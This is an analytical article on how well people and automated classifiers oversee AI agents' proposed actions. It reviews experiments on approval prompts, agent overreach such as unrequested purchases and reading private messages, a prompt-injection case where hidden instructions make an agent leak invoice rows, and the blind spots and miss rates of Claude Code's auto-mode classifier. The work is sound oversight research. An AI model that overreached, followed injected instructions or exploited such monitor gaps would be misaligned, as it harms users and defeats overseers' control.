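If α is 0.9, a single later outcome cuts the weight of a failure to a tenth. Spektor and Wulff (2021), in *Myopia drives reckless behavior in response to over-taxation*, fitted this model to 246 people who chose repeatedly between a safe option and two that occasionally produced a large loss. About a third forgot quickly, with an α of at least 0.85. Just after a large loss, their odds of choosing the safe option were 2.6 times as high as usual, but the effect had disappeared by the next choice. Nearly two-thirds had an α of 0.15 or less and stayed more cautious for at least three choices.

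The delayed reaction to rare losses that Erev described earlier could produce a temporary drop below the usual level. Erev and Marx (2023), in *Humans as intuitive classifiers*, report that shortly after a rare loss, people can be more willing to take the risk than after a gain. But according to *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect*, rare losses have this effect only when people also see what the option they rejected would have paid, and approvers seldom see that. Failures also weren't rare in the coding study, where a third of the tasks failed visibly, and the study never tested anyone more than two tasks after a failure in the same round.

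Whatever the cause, the correctly completed task in between gave participants little reason to relax, because they saw only that its code had passed the checks, and code with hidden defects also passed them.

Participants improved after the researchers showed them their results for the first three tasks. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They did extra checking equally often in both rounds but recognised the defect more often in the second. Practice may explain some of the improvement. One participant also said that failing a task they thought they had done well made them suspect a trap. Programmers at work rarely get a list of the mistakes they missed, but tests with planted defects could give them one.

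### A display that raised false confidence

A better display might show people what to check. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that searches the web and uses websites. Its ordinary display lists every step with a screenshot. In a first study, 12 people asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Six times the agent couldn't find the youth price and made one up, and only three people noticed.

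The researchers then built a display that lists a task's requirements, marks each one as met, contradicted or unknown, and links each one to the evidence. It also lists the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people used both displays to judge finished answers, half of which were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments that were correct | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
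| Confidence when they accepted a right answer (out of 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy came from two right answers that people rejected with the ordinary display. The time saving is also uncertain, because its confidence interval includes zero.

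The change in confidence is more worrying, though it too rests on few judgments. With the ordinary display, people were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so low confidence was a useful hint to look again. With the new display, they were about equally sure of both. One likely reason is that the display showed a green tick whenever the agent had recorded a requirement as met, even if the record was wrong. One participant accepted an answer because the steps, requirements and assumptions all "make sense to me".

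### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

People may also overlook a problem because they look only where the agent is working. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites, each with one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box that shares personal data. Their 22 participants used eight of the sites themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, on the other eight. The supervision was simulated. Participants watched a recording of the agent, and letting it play counted as approval, while skipping it counted as disagreement.

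For ten of the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation more often as supervisors than when working alone. They avoided it equally often for four and less often for two. For the ticked box, the share who avoided it rose from 33% when working alone to 80% when supervising. But each percentage comes from only about a dozen people, and much of the supervisors' success was due to the agent. In an earlier test without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. On those 11 sites, supervisors could avoid the manipulation by letting the recording play, and at least 91% avoided it on each.

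Supervisors did worst on the five tasks where Operator had stopped to ask, with success rates from 25% to 82%. People working alone also found these five hardest, so the agent's question didn't necessarily make anyone careless. But an agent that refers only its difficult cases to a person may be referring the ones that people also handle badly. Supervisors often avoided a manipulation by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, and the study doesn't show how many harmless tasks they would have stopped for the same reason.

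Supervisors were slightly less aware of the manipulation, even though they avoided it more often. They reported noticing nothing in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several said they had looked only at the product the agent picked. One said, "I did not even see other ones." An approver can make the same mistake by checking that a deletion command is correct without looking at what else is in the folder.

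### Finished work and proposed actions

Reviewing finished code is a good way to catch faults, because the reviewer can run the code on invented bookings, see it fail and send it back. An approver can't try out a permanent deletion unless the software offers a preview. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves an agent's general plan can't catch a wrong detail in a later command. If the agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, such as deleting a database, the person has no control left.

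Approving an action can also be easier than reviewing code. If the prompt shows the database's name, an approver may need only seconds to see that it is the live one, whereas the room-booking defect took minutes of thought. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they also had to review code again after every correction, because the agent might have changed something else.

The 39% success rate in the coding study can't serve as an estimate for approvers. Participants had good reason to be suspicious, since two-thirds of the agent's first solutions were wrong, while an approver may go months without a dangerous request. But nothing bad happened if participants missed a defect. One said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked more if the stakes had been high.

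### What a feeling of having checked is worth

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on how far a reviewer's approval can be trusted. They asked 86 programmers to judge assertions, which are lines of code that specify what must be true of a function's result. The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions but also 51% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

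If 100 of an agent's 1,000 assertions were wrong, reviewers like these would accept about 665 of the 900 correct ones and 51 of the 100 wrong ones. About 7% of the accepted assertions would still be wrong, compared with 10% before review. The reviewers would also reject about 235 correct assertions.

Explanations didn't improve the programmers' judgments overall. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, the programmers judged 54% of assertions correctly, compared with 63% without an explanation, though that difference could be chance. They were also more confident with the incomplete explanation. The agent's description in an approval prompt, such as "Run the test suite", can also be accurate but incomplete.

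An approver's statement that they checked a request is therefore weak evidence that the request is safe, but a record of what they checked can be much stronger. A report that the tests passed is no evidence against the refund defect, because the defective code passed them too. If the approver instead reports entering a charge and an equal refund and getting a balance of zero, that rules out the defect, because the defective code would have given a different balance.

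## Two experiments with redesigned approval systems

People supervising an agent often miss a problem because they don't know what to look for. Two experiments from 2026 tested approval systems redesigned to help with this. In one, people set standing rules before the agent started, so they wouldn't have to judge every action as it came up. In the other, the approval prompt explained how the proposed action followed from the agent's earlier steps.

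### An assistant's day under three systems

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 US residents who worked outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions while sorting an inbox, arranging a ride to the airport and writing up the travel plans. The user's requests called for 11 of these, such as booking the ride for $35. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

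Participants used one of three systems. With *per-action approval*, they answered a prompt for every action. With the *model-assisted* system, an AI model had already allowed eight actions and left ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant. With *standing rules*, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

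The people with standing rules stopped the least overreach. Such rules might be expected to protect against fatigue, because someone who never wants an assistant to read their private messages can say so once instead of having to spot the request among many others.

| | Per-action approval | Model-assisted | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
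| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time per person, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, Yan estimates that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), allowing about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person. Standing rules also blocked 14.5 points less than the model-assisted system, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

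The rules cut the number of prompts by 40% but saved little time on the first day. Participants spent about 31 seconds setting the rules and 98 seconds answering prompts. On a similar second day, they would not need to set the rules again, so they would save about 45 seconds compared with per-action approval.

### Rules that mostly said "ask"

The 35 people with standing rules set 140 rules in total and chose "ask" for 114 of them. Sixteen chose "ask" for all four categories. Choosing "ask" settles nothing in advance, because it only brings back the approval prompt.

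| Rule | Overreach actions covered | Went ahead | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

A person had therefore explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead. Careless "allow" rules accounted for only 15.

"Ask" was often a reasonable choice. For spending, "never" would have blocked the ride to the airport as well as the lounge pass, and "allow" would have let both through. Both of the assistant's proposals involving private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing legitimate in that category, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", 10 chose "never" and two chose "allow". They couldn't have known that the assistant would never need private information for a legitimate reason. If all 35 had chosen "never" for this category and kept their other answers,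 they would have blocked 54% of the overreach instead of 40%, about as much as people with the model-assisted system blocked.

Some participants did not turn their firm opinions into firm rules. Before the simulated day, everyone judged two examples from each category. Participants who later set rules answered "allow" to both examples or "never" to both in 22 cases, but they set the matching rule in only 11 of them. During the day, the assistant asked permission 56 times for a kind of overreach that the participant had earlier said it should never commit, and participants approved 24 of these requests. They may have had good reasons once they saw the details, but a prompt offers less protection than a rule that holds people to their earlier answer.

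### $12 of insurance, a deleted file and private messages

Yan published the approval rate for each overreach action. The standing-rules column covers only people whose rule was "ask", because nobody else saw a prompt.

| Overreach action | Per-action approval | Model-assisted | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
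| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

With per-action approval, 12 of 34 people approved each of three actions with very different risks. The insurance can cost the user at most $12. The deletion is permanent, though an old timesheet may be worthless. Letting the assistant read private messages can't be undone either, and the user may not remember everything they contain. Since people approved all three equally often, they may have given little weight to whether they could reverse an action. This is weak evidence, because with so few people the true approval rates could still differ by 10 or 20 points. Participants did distinguish between some actions, and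 were most reluctant to let the assistant post publicly.

Some approvals in the table weren't mistakes, because Yan counts an action as overreach if the user's requests didn't call for it, even if it would do no harm. Most people were happy for the assistant to call the airport, and some may have wanted the insurance. With the airport call excluded, people approved 32% of the overreach requests with per-action approval and 61% with standing rules, so that call doesn't explain the gap.

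### Why people approved more under their own rules

Part of the increase arises because people who chose "never" didn't see prompts. The approval rate for reading private messages appears to double, from 35% to 74%, because the second figure leaves out the 10 people who chose "never". Among all 35 participants, the assistant read the messages of 19, or 54%. The same correction for all seven actions lowers the approval rate under standing rules from 67% to 60%, compared with 40% for per-action approval. A gap of 20 points therefore remains even if everyone with a "never" rule would have refused and everyone with an "allow" rule would have approved.

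Fatigue can't easily explain this gap, because people with standing rules answered fewer prompts. The prevalence effect can't easily explain it either. Overreach made up 39% of the prompts with per-action approval, 52% with standing rules and 70% with the model-assisted system. If people had been missing overreach because it was rare, they should have approved it most often with per-action approval, but they approved it least often there.

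Yan's participants reported similarly high control with all three systems, which gives no support to the explanation that people with standing rules relaxed because they felt in control. A single rating at the end of the day could have missed a small difference, though. Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein propose a similar effect in *Misplaced Confidences*, where feeling more control over private information makes people more willing to disclose it, sometimes so much that they end up less protected.

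Another possibility is that people treated the prompt as proof that the system was working. They had told the assistant to ask, so when it did, they may have seen the request as good behaviour rather than a warning. This is a guess, because Yan did not collect people's reasons for approving.

The groups may also have differed from the start. Yan first assigned people to the three systems at random. After exclusions, this left 34 people with per-action approval, 44 with the model-assisted system and 16 with standing rules. Yan then recruited more people and gave them all standing rules, which added 19 to that group, so more than half of it was not randomly assigned. The late recruits did not create the result, though, because the gap between standing rules and per-action approval was larger without them, at 25.0 points (9.8 to 40.2).

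The imbalance in the original groups is more worrying. If each person was equally likely to get each system, chance alone would produce groups this uneven only about once in 600 experiments. Yan's counts include only people who finished, so the imbalance may have arisen because more people quit when they had to set rules first. If wary people were more likely to quit, the remaining group would have approved more under any system. If impatient people quit instead, the true gap is larger than Yan's estimate.

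Standing rules would probably work less well outside the experiment, because software would have to recognise which actions each rule covers. Yan had matched the 18 actions to their categories in advance. In a separate test, an AI model sorted 120 tools, the functions that an agent can call, using only their names and descriptions. Simulated "never" rules based on its answers missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked. Many of these tools were deliberately ambiguous, so the usual failure rate may be lower. Sending the cases the model was unsure about to the user reduced the 14% to 11%, but the user could still approve them.

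Yan suggests that before people choose an "ask" rule, software could show them which kinds of request the rule would send back to them. The software could also learn from their repeated decisions and propose narrower rules for them to confirm, such as always allowing messages to one person. But participants with "ask" rules approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw, so software that learned from their answers would often propose allowing more of it.

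### A forbidden report for a permitted recipient

Yan's participants could at least read what each action would do. Many approval prompts, such as one to run `npm test`, don't show the consequences, and sometimes the fact an approver needs to decide appeared several steps earlier in the agent's work.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor "summary totals only". One supplier's note contains hidden instructions, which the agent follows by copying the complete invoice rows into `report.csv`. It then asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

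This request looks harmless because the user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. The approver can recognise the danger only by connecting the user's restriction, the copied rows and the attachment.

Hossain and colleagues designed a prompt called the Cumulative Consent Ledger to make this connection. A monitor records what the agent actually does and which files it builds from which others, without relying on the agent's account. The prompt quotes the user's original restriction and names the exact file and recipient. Text just above the buttons reads, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows," and adds that approving would send this file to the auditor. The approver can open the records behind the statement. The prompt includes no judgment on whether the action breaks the restriction, so the approver still has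 to decide.

### Four versions of the prompt

Hossain and colleagues tested the ledger on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one of four prompts to answer 12 requests, for a total of 960 decisions across the group. Half of the requests broke the user's restrictions. A third of these violations were evident from the action's details, such as a prohibited recipient. Spotting the others required knowing the earlier steps.

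The simplest prompt gave only a short description of the action. Another added the exact details, such as the file and recipient. A third also included the user's restriction and a full chronological log of the agent's steps. The ledger contained the same facts as this log but linked the relevant ones.

| Prompt | Dangerous requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time per decision | Workload score |
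|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| Restriction and full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

People approved dangerous requests 30.8 percentage points less often with the ledger than with the short description. Most of that drop came from giving people more facts, since the plain log, which gave the facts without linking them, lowered approvals by 22.5 points. After adjustment, people approved dangerous requests 7.9 points less often with the ledger than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points less often to 3.8 points more often, so the ledger may be substantially better than the log or no better.

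The pattern of the gains doesn't show whether the ledger helps by connecting earlier steps either. If it does, it should help most when the danger lies in those steps. Compared with the log, the ledger reduced dangerous approvals by about 9 percentage points for those requests (from 29 to 22 out of 80), and by nearly as much, about 8 points, for requests whose own details revealed the danger (from 10 to 7 out of 40). When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with the ledger and the same number with the log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may be too short to explain such a chain, and that a diagram might do better.

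People also became more suspicious as the prompts grew more detailed, refusing 17 of 120 harmless requests with the ledger and 10 with the short description. A rough estimate from signal detection theory is that people with the short description would have approved about 43% of the dangerous requests if they had only lowered their threshold for refusing until they refused as many harmless ones as the ledger's users. The remaining fall, from 43% to 24%, reflects a better ability to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones.

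However, people took twice as long to decide with the ledger as with the short description, and they found the work much more demanding. They decided about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log, but the workload was nearly the same. Linking the facts seems to have spared people some searching, though they still had a lot to read.

The display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested made people more confident in wrong answers. The ledger didn't appear to have this effect, and its users' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better than log users' confidence did. But the ledger's statements in this experiment were all correct, whereas some of the display's green ticks were wrong. Hossain and colleagues say the next study should include wrong or incomplete statements, to find out whether approvers notice them.

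Such statements would occur in practice, because the monitor makes mistakes. In a separate test on 120 violations, it detected 107, missed seven and classified the other six as having too little evidence to judge. An approver might see a reassuring prompt for the seven it missed. When the researchers withheld some records of the agent's actions, the monitor detected 51 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69 with full records.

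Hossain and colleagues also let the monitor block actions without asking anyone. This reduced the number of test runs in which one agent carried out forbidden actions from 52 to 6 out of 120. The agent also completed fewer harmless tasks, 100 out of 120 instead of 104. The researchers conclude that software should handle the clear cases, refer the uncertain ones to a person, and explain what evidence is missing.

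### Dangerous requests at 39% and 50%

Neither experiment tested rare failures. Overreach made up 39% of the actions in Yan's simulated day, and half of Hossain's requests were dangerous. Studies of approval often use high failure rates. Threats were about a third of the commands in the browser game that Wauters analysed, and half or more of the answers were wrong in the two studies where Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to judge finished work. Dhanorkar and colleagues complain more broadly that most experiments on AI oversight use artificial checking tasks, which disconnects research from practice.

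People refuse more often when so many requests are bad. Yan's participants with per-action approval approved about 73% of all prompts, as did Hossain's volunteers with the short description, while Claude Code's users approve 97%. Yan's participants also refused 60% of the overreaching requests, whereas only 13.6% of the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused the one dangerous command in their session. The tasks and people differed in many ways, but the prevalence effect would predict this contrast.

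Researchers who study identity checks have the same problem. *You shall not pass*, a study of how people detect fake IDs, used fakes in as few as 20% of trials in its first experiment and 10% in the next two. It notes that the real share is probably below 1%. People made more mistakes on whichever kind of ID was rarer, so the researchers expect their results to underestimate errors in real checks. Hossain and colleagues likewise expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, and recommend testing different rates of violations.

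False alarms would also be a much bigger problem at a realistic base rate. Hossain's volunteers with the ledger refused 91 dangerous requests and 17 harmless ones, so 84% of their refusals were right. If only one request in 5,000 were dangerous and they refused the same share of each kind, they would refuse about 708 harmless requests in every 5,000, and only one refusal in about 935 would be right. Few approvers would keep refusing requests at that rate, and their colleagues would probably not let them.

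Real approvers would probably refuse fewer harmless requests than Hossain's volunteers did. Claude Code's users refuse about 3%. If the volunteers refused harmless requests at that rate but were still as good at telling them from dangerous ones, they would approve about 73% of dangerous requests with the short description and 54% with the ledger.

Even this smaller benefit could be worth the time. At $120 an hour, the ledger's extra 17 seconds cost about 56 cents per request. If one request in 5,000 is dangerous, raising the share of dangerous requests caught by 19 percentage points justifies that expense if a disaster would cost more than about $15,000.

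Nobody knows whether the ledger's advantage would last. It might grow, because people who rarely find anything tend to search less, and one sentence above the buttons takes less searching than a 12-step log. But it might shrink, because an approver who has read a thousand harmless statements in the same place may stop reading them. The two effects could also differ between prompts, so the ledger's advantage over the log at a 50% base rate doesn't guarantee any advantage at one in 5,000.

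The stakes were unrealistic too. Yan's participants received $10 for taking part, Hossain's volunteers received nothing, and nobody could lose money or data because of an answer in either experiment. The most expensive overreach in Yan's simulated day was the $25 lounge pass, so even participants who treated the simulation as real had no severe loss to consider. The experiments therefore show little about whether people give enough weight to such losses.

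Researchers use so many dangerous requests because, at a low base rate, they would need far more decisions to collect enough of them. At a rate of one in 5,000, Hossain's 960 decisions would probably have included none. Collecting 120 dangerous requests for each prompt, as in the experiment, would take 600,000 decisions per prompt, or about 5,500 hours of work with the ledger.

A cheaper design, like Anthropic's, would show each person one dangerous request among many harmless ones. Comparing all four prompts, with 120 people per prompt and 50 harmless requests per person, would take 480 people up to half an hour each. One dangerous request in 51 is about 100 times the rate in the example. But by running the test at two or three base rates, researchers could see whether the ledger's advantage grows or shrinks as dangerous requests become rarer.

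## Claude Code's automated review and limits on how often people are asked

Clearer prompts can't help approvers who have stopped reading them. Software can also ask people less often, so that each prompt is more likely to matter. Claude Code's auto mode takes this approach, and its classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than the 1,053 testers refused.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic published the design in March 2026 and has added to it since. A proposed action goes through these steps until one of them settles it:

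1. *Permission rules.* A "deny" rule set by the user or the company blocks the action outright. Narrow "allow" rules let an action run, but auto mode suspends any that would let every program run, such as a rule allowing all Python commands.
2. *Safe tools.* Tools on a fixed list that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run without a check.
3. *Project edits.* The agent can create and change files inside the project folder without a check, because the user can review these edits in a version control system such as Git.
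4. *Fast filter.* Shell commands, web requests and everything else go to the classifier, a language model. It first gives a bare yes or no on whether to block, with instructions to block when in doubt.
5. *Second check.* If the filter flags the action, the model looks at the same information again and reasons step by step. It compares the action with more than twenty blocking rules, then with a short list of exceptions, then with what the user asked for.

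By August, Anthropic had added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending code or passwords to an outside service. Users who want such an action have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Companies can add their own hard refusals. For a limit that must hold in every case, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, because a developer's exceptions can override a company's softer blocking rules.

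When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and either looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. In the March version, a run with no user present stopped at that point.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. This prevents the agent from arguing its way past the check, but it also means the classifier can't tell whether the agent found a job's number in a search or made it up. Like a person, the classifier may not be able to tell what `npm test` will run. It can take the test script's contents into account if the agent wrote the script during the session, but it may not see a script that was already in the project.

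### Error rates on different kinds of danger

The 17% miss rate from March comes from 52 real cases of overreach, which Anthropic collected from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history.

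Later tests covered other kinds of danger. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. In an independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode with AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests that were often vague about which jobs, files or services the agent could touch.

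| Date | What auto mode had to judge | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 10,000 actions from employees' work | – | 0.4% |
| March 2026 | 52 real cases of overreach | 17% | – |
| March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | – |
| April 2026 | 253 actions in AmPermBench | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| August 2026 | The commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% | – |
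| August 2026 | Apollo's attacks, before and after the changes | 12%, then 7% | – |

Among the Apollo attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The improvement therefore wasn't limited to examples Anthropic had studied. The attacks were deliberately malicious, so the 7% is not an estimate for an agent's ordinary mistakes.

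Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, and none of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off, so the result is better evidence of the models' own resistance than of auto mode's protection.

The AmPermBench result looks far worse than the others, but Ji and colleagues warn against comparing it directly with the 17%. They deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, such as two similarly named jobs with different owners. Project edits, which auto mode doesn't check, made up 36.8% of the agent's actions. Some project files recorded the state of jobs and stored data, so editing one could amount to deleting something. The agent often made such edits because it couldn't find the usual command in the test environment,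 a problem that may be less common in real work.

Even among the 160 actions that the classifier checked, it missed 64 of the 91 that went beyond the request (70.3%). It blocked 30% of unauthorised actions and 32% of authorised ones, so overall a block was no evidence that an action was unauthorised. Results varied by task. When the agent was cancelling jobs, auto mode stopped 15 of 32 unauthorised actions and only 6 of 57 authorised ones. More than half of the false alarms came from restarting services, where the agent kept retrying blocked commands.

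Auto mode raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely only from 29.7% to 32.8%. An AI model decided which actions were authorised, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50. Anthropic has changed auto mode's classifier since April, and nobody has published a repeat of the test.

### The running example with three kinds of review

In the running example, an average of one in 5,000 requests would destroy data worth $200,000. If reviewers miss a share *m* of these dangerous requests, the expected loss per 5,000 requests is *m* × $200,000. The table uses the results of Anthropic's experiment.

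| Who can block a request | Dangerous commands allowed, out of 1,053 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| The tested people | 910 | $173,000 |
| The classifier | 116 | $22,000 |
| Either of them | 110 | $21,000 |

Adding the tested people to the classifier saves about $1,140 per 5,000 requests, or 23 cents per request. At $120 an hour, 23 cents pays for seven seconds of a person's time. If people take longer than that to answer a prompt, their review costs more than it saves, even before counting the harmless requests they refuse.

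These people add so little for two reasons. First, the classifier leaves only 11% of the danger for anyone else to catch, so even a perfect reviewer could save at most $22,000. Second, they refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed.

An attentive person who caught half of those 116 would reduce the expected loss to $11,000. Reading all 5,000 requests would cost $5,000, so the net saving would be about $6,000. To break even, the person would have to catch about 23% of the dangers the classifier misses.

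These figures assume that real dangers resemble the commands in the experiment. If the classifier missed 17% of them, as it did with real overreach in March, the expected loss with the classifier alone would be $34,000. If auto mode missed 81%, as in AmPermBench, the expected loss would be $162,000. Attentive people therefore reduce the expected loss much more when requests are vague.

### How filtering changes what people see

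The prevalence effect suggests that people would catch more dangers if a larger share of their prompts were dangerous, and a filter can raise that share. In March, the fast filter alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the overreach. After the second check, those rates were 0.4% and 17%. Applying these rates to 5,000 requests gives a very different base rate for each group.

| Requests | Number | Share that are dangerous | Expected loss if they all run |
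|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | $200,000 |
| Blocked after the second check | 21 | 1 in 25 | $166,000 |
| Flagged, then cleared by the second check | 405 | 1 in 3,900 | $20,800 |
| Never flagged | 4,574 | 1 in 69,000 | $13,200 |

Although one in 25 blocked requests is dangerous, showing them to people gains little, because the classifier has already stopped them and a person can help only by releasing the harmless ones. At $10 each, the 20 false alarms cost only $200. With the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people still approved 24% of dangerous requests. If people released that share of the dangerous requests here, they would add $40,000 to the expected loss. This is a strong argument for hard refusals, and for letting the agent look for another route before anyone asks the user.

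A careful person could do more good by reading the requests that the second check cleared, which auto mode currently lets run. Reading all 405 would cost $405 and, if the reader caught half of the dangers, would save $10,400. Reading the 4,574 that the filter never flagged would cost $4,574 and save $6,600. Users can also judge the cleared requests well, since the classifier usually errs by misjudging what they agreed to. However, the savings estimate for these requests rests on about five of Anthropic's 52 cases. Dangerous requests are also almost as rare among the cleared requests as among requests in general, so readers would still face the prevalence effect.

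A return to manual approval is a warning sign. If false alarms were independent and affected 0.4% of harmless actions, the classifier would block three harmless actions in a row about once in 16 million sets of three. But false alarms are not always independent, because an agent can retry the same harmless command and be blocked each time, as some did in AmPermBench. The user should therefore find out what the classifier blocked before approving anything else.

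### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

Software that passes some requests to people has to decide how many. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this choice with a reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests accumulate. After ℓ requests, the reviewer's chance of catching a danger is

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)).

The capacity *C* is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every danger in the first 25 requests. The share caught then falls to 60% by the 45th request and is 20% from the 65th onwards.

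Turan applied the model to 125 agent actions, most of which an AI model had scored for risk. The software allows actions below a chosen score and escalates the rest to the simulated reviewer. Escalating too few lets dangerous actions run without review, while escalating too many tires the reviewer before some of the dangerous ones arrive.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangers missed at that share | Dangers missed if everything is escalated |
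|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A designer who ignored reviewer fatigue would escalate more actions. When Turan assumed a perfect reviewer and penalized allowing a catastrophic action 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, the best policy was to escalate almost everything.

Turan stresses that this is a simulation. It assumes that the reviewer's reliability declines, and the simulated reviewer never takes a break. Anthropic's testers did refuse fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but some of that decline may reflect which testers got that far. The percentages in the table are also not a guide to ordinary work, because Turan classed 83 of the 125 actions (66%) as needing approval or blocking.

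In the model, escalating fewer requests improves safety only if the risk scores are good enough to identify which requests to leave out. If the scores were useless, the extra requests would be as likely to be dangerous as the others. Even an exhausted reviewer would catch 20% of the extra dangers, so escalating everything would be safest. In AmPermBench, auto mode mostly failed to identify which requests to leave out.

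### The case for supporting human approvers

Asking people less often may also leave them less able to judge the requests they do see. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who rely on an agent practise the underlying work less, so they become worse at spotting its mistakes. The argument builds on what Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation, that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. In auto mode, a programmer who hasn't judged a command for weeks could suddenly have to take over after three blocks in a row, when the session may already be going wrong.

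Mitchell and colleagues cite research linking heavy use of AI and other automation to weaker skills and less critical thinking, but they don't present a study that tracked whether people who approve agent actions lose the ability to do it. Clicking through 50 prompts a day also gives approvers little useful practice, since they rarely learn whether they were right. No longer doing the programming is probably a greater risk to their skills than seeing fewer prompts.

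They also worry that if developers treat approvals as a sign of good work in training, agents could learn from a tired approver's clicks to write confident summaries that people approve without thinking. This is a hypothesis, but it supports Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's explanations from the classifier.

They propose that approvers write down their own judgment before seeing the agent's recommendation, or review related actions together. They also suggest that employers schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them do some work without AI, and run seeded tests. Reviewing actions together suits code changes but not deletions, which may be permanent by the time anyone reviews them.

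Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that the person who approves an action should not benefit from its approval. This may help when a programmer gives too little weight to severe damage because it would fall on someone else. But a separate reviewer takes more time and may know less about what the programmer asked for.

Nobody has tested these measures together. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring approvers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may dislike systems that make them think harder. But if the measures helped people catch half of the dangers the classifier misses, instead of 5%, they would save almost $10,000 more per 5,000 requests in the running example.

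The running example supports Anthropic's advice to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, provided a disaster would cost enough. With the classifier, reading every request is worthwhile only if a disaster would cost more than about $91,000, compared with $10,000 without it. The $91,000 threshold would drop to about $9,000 if one request in 500 were dangerous, as might be true of some work on live systems.

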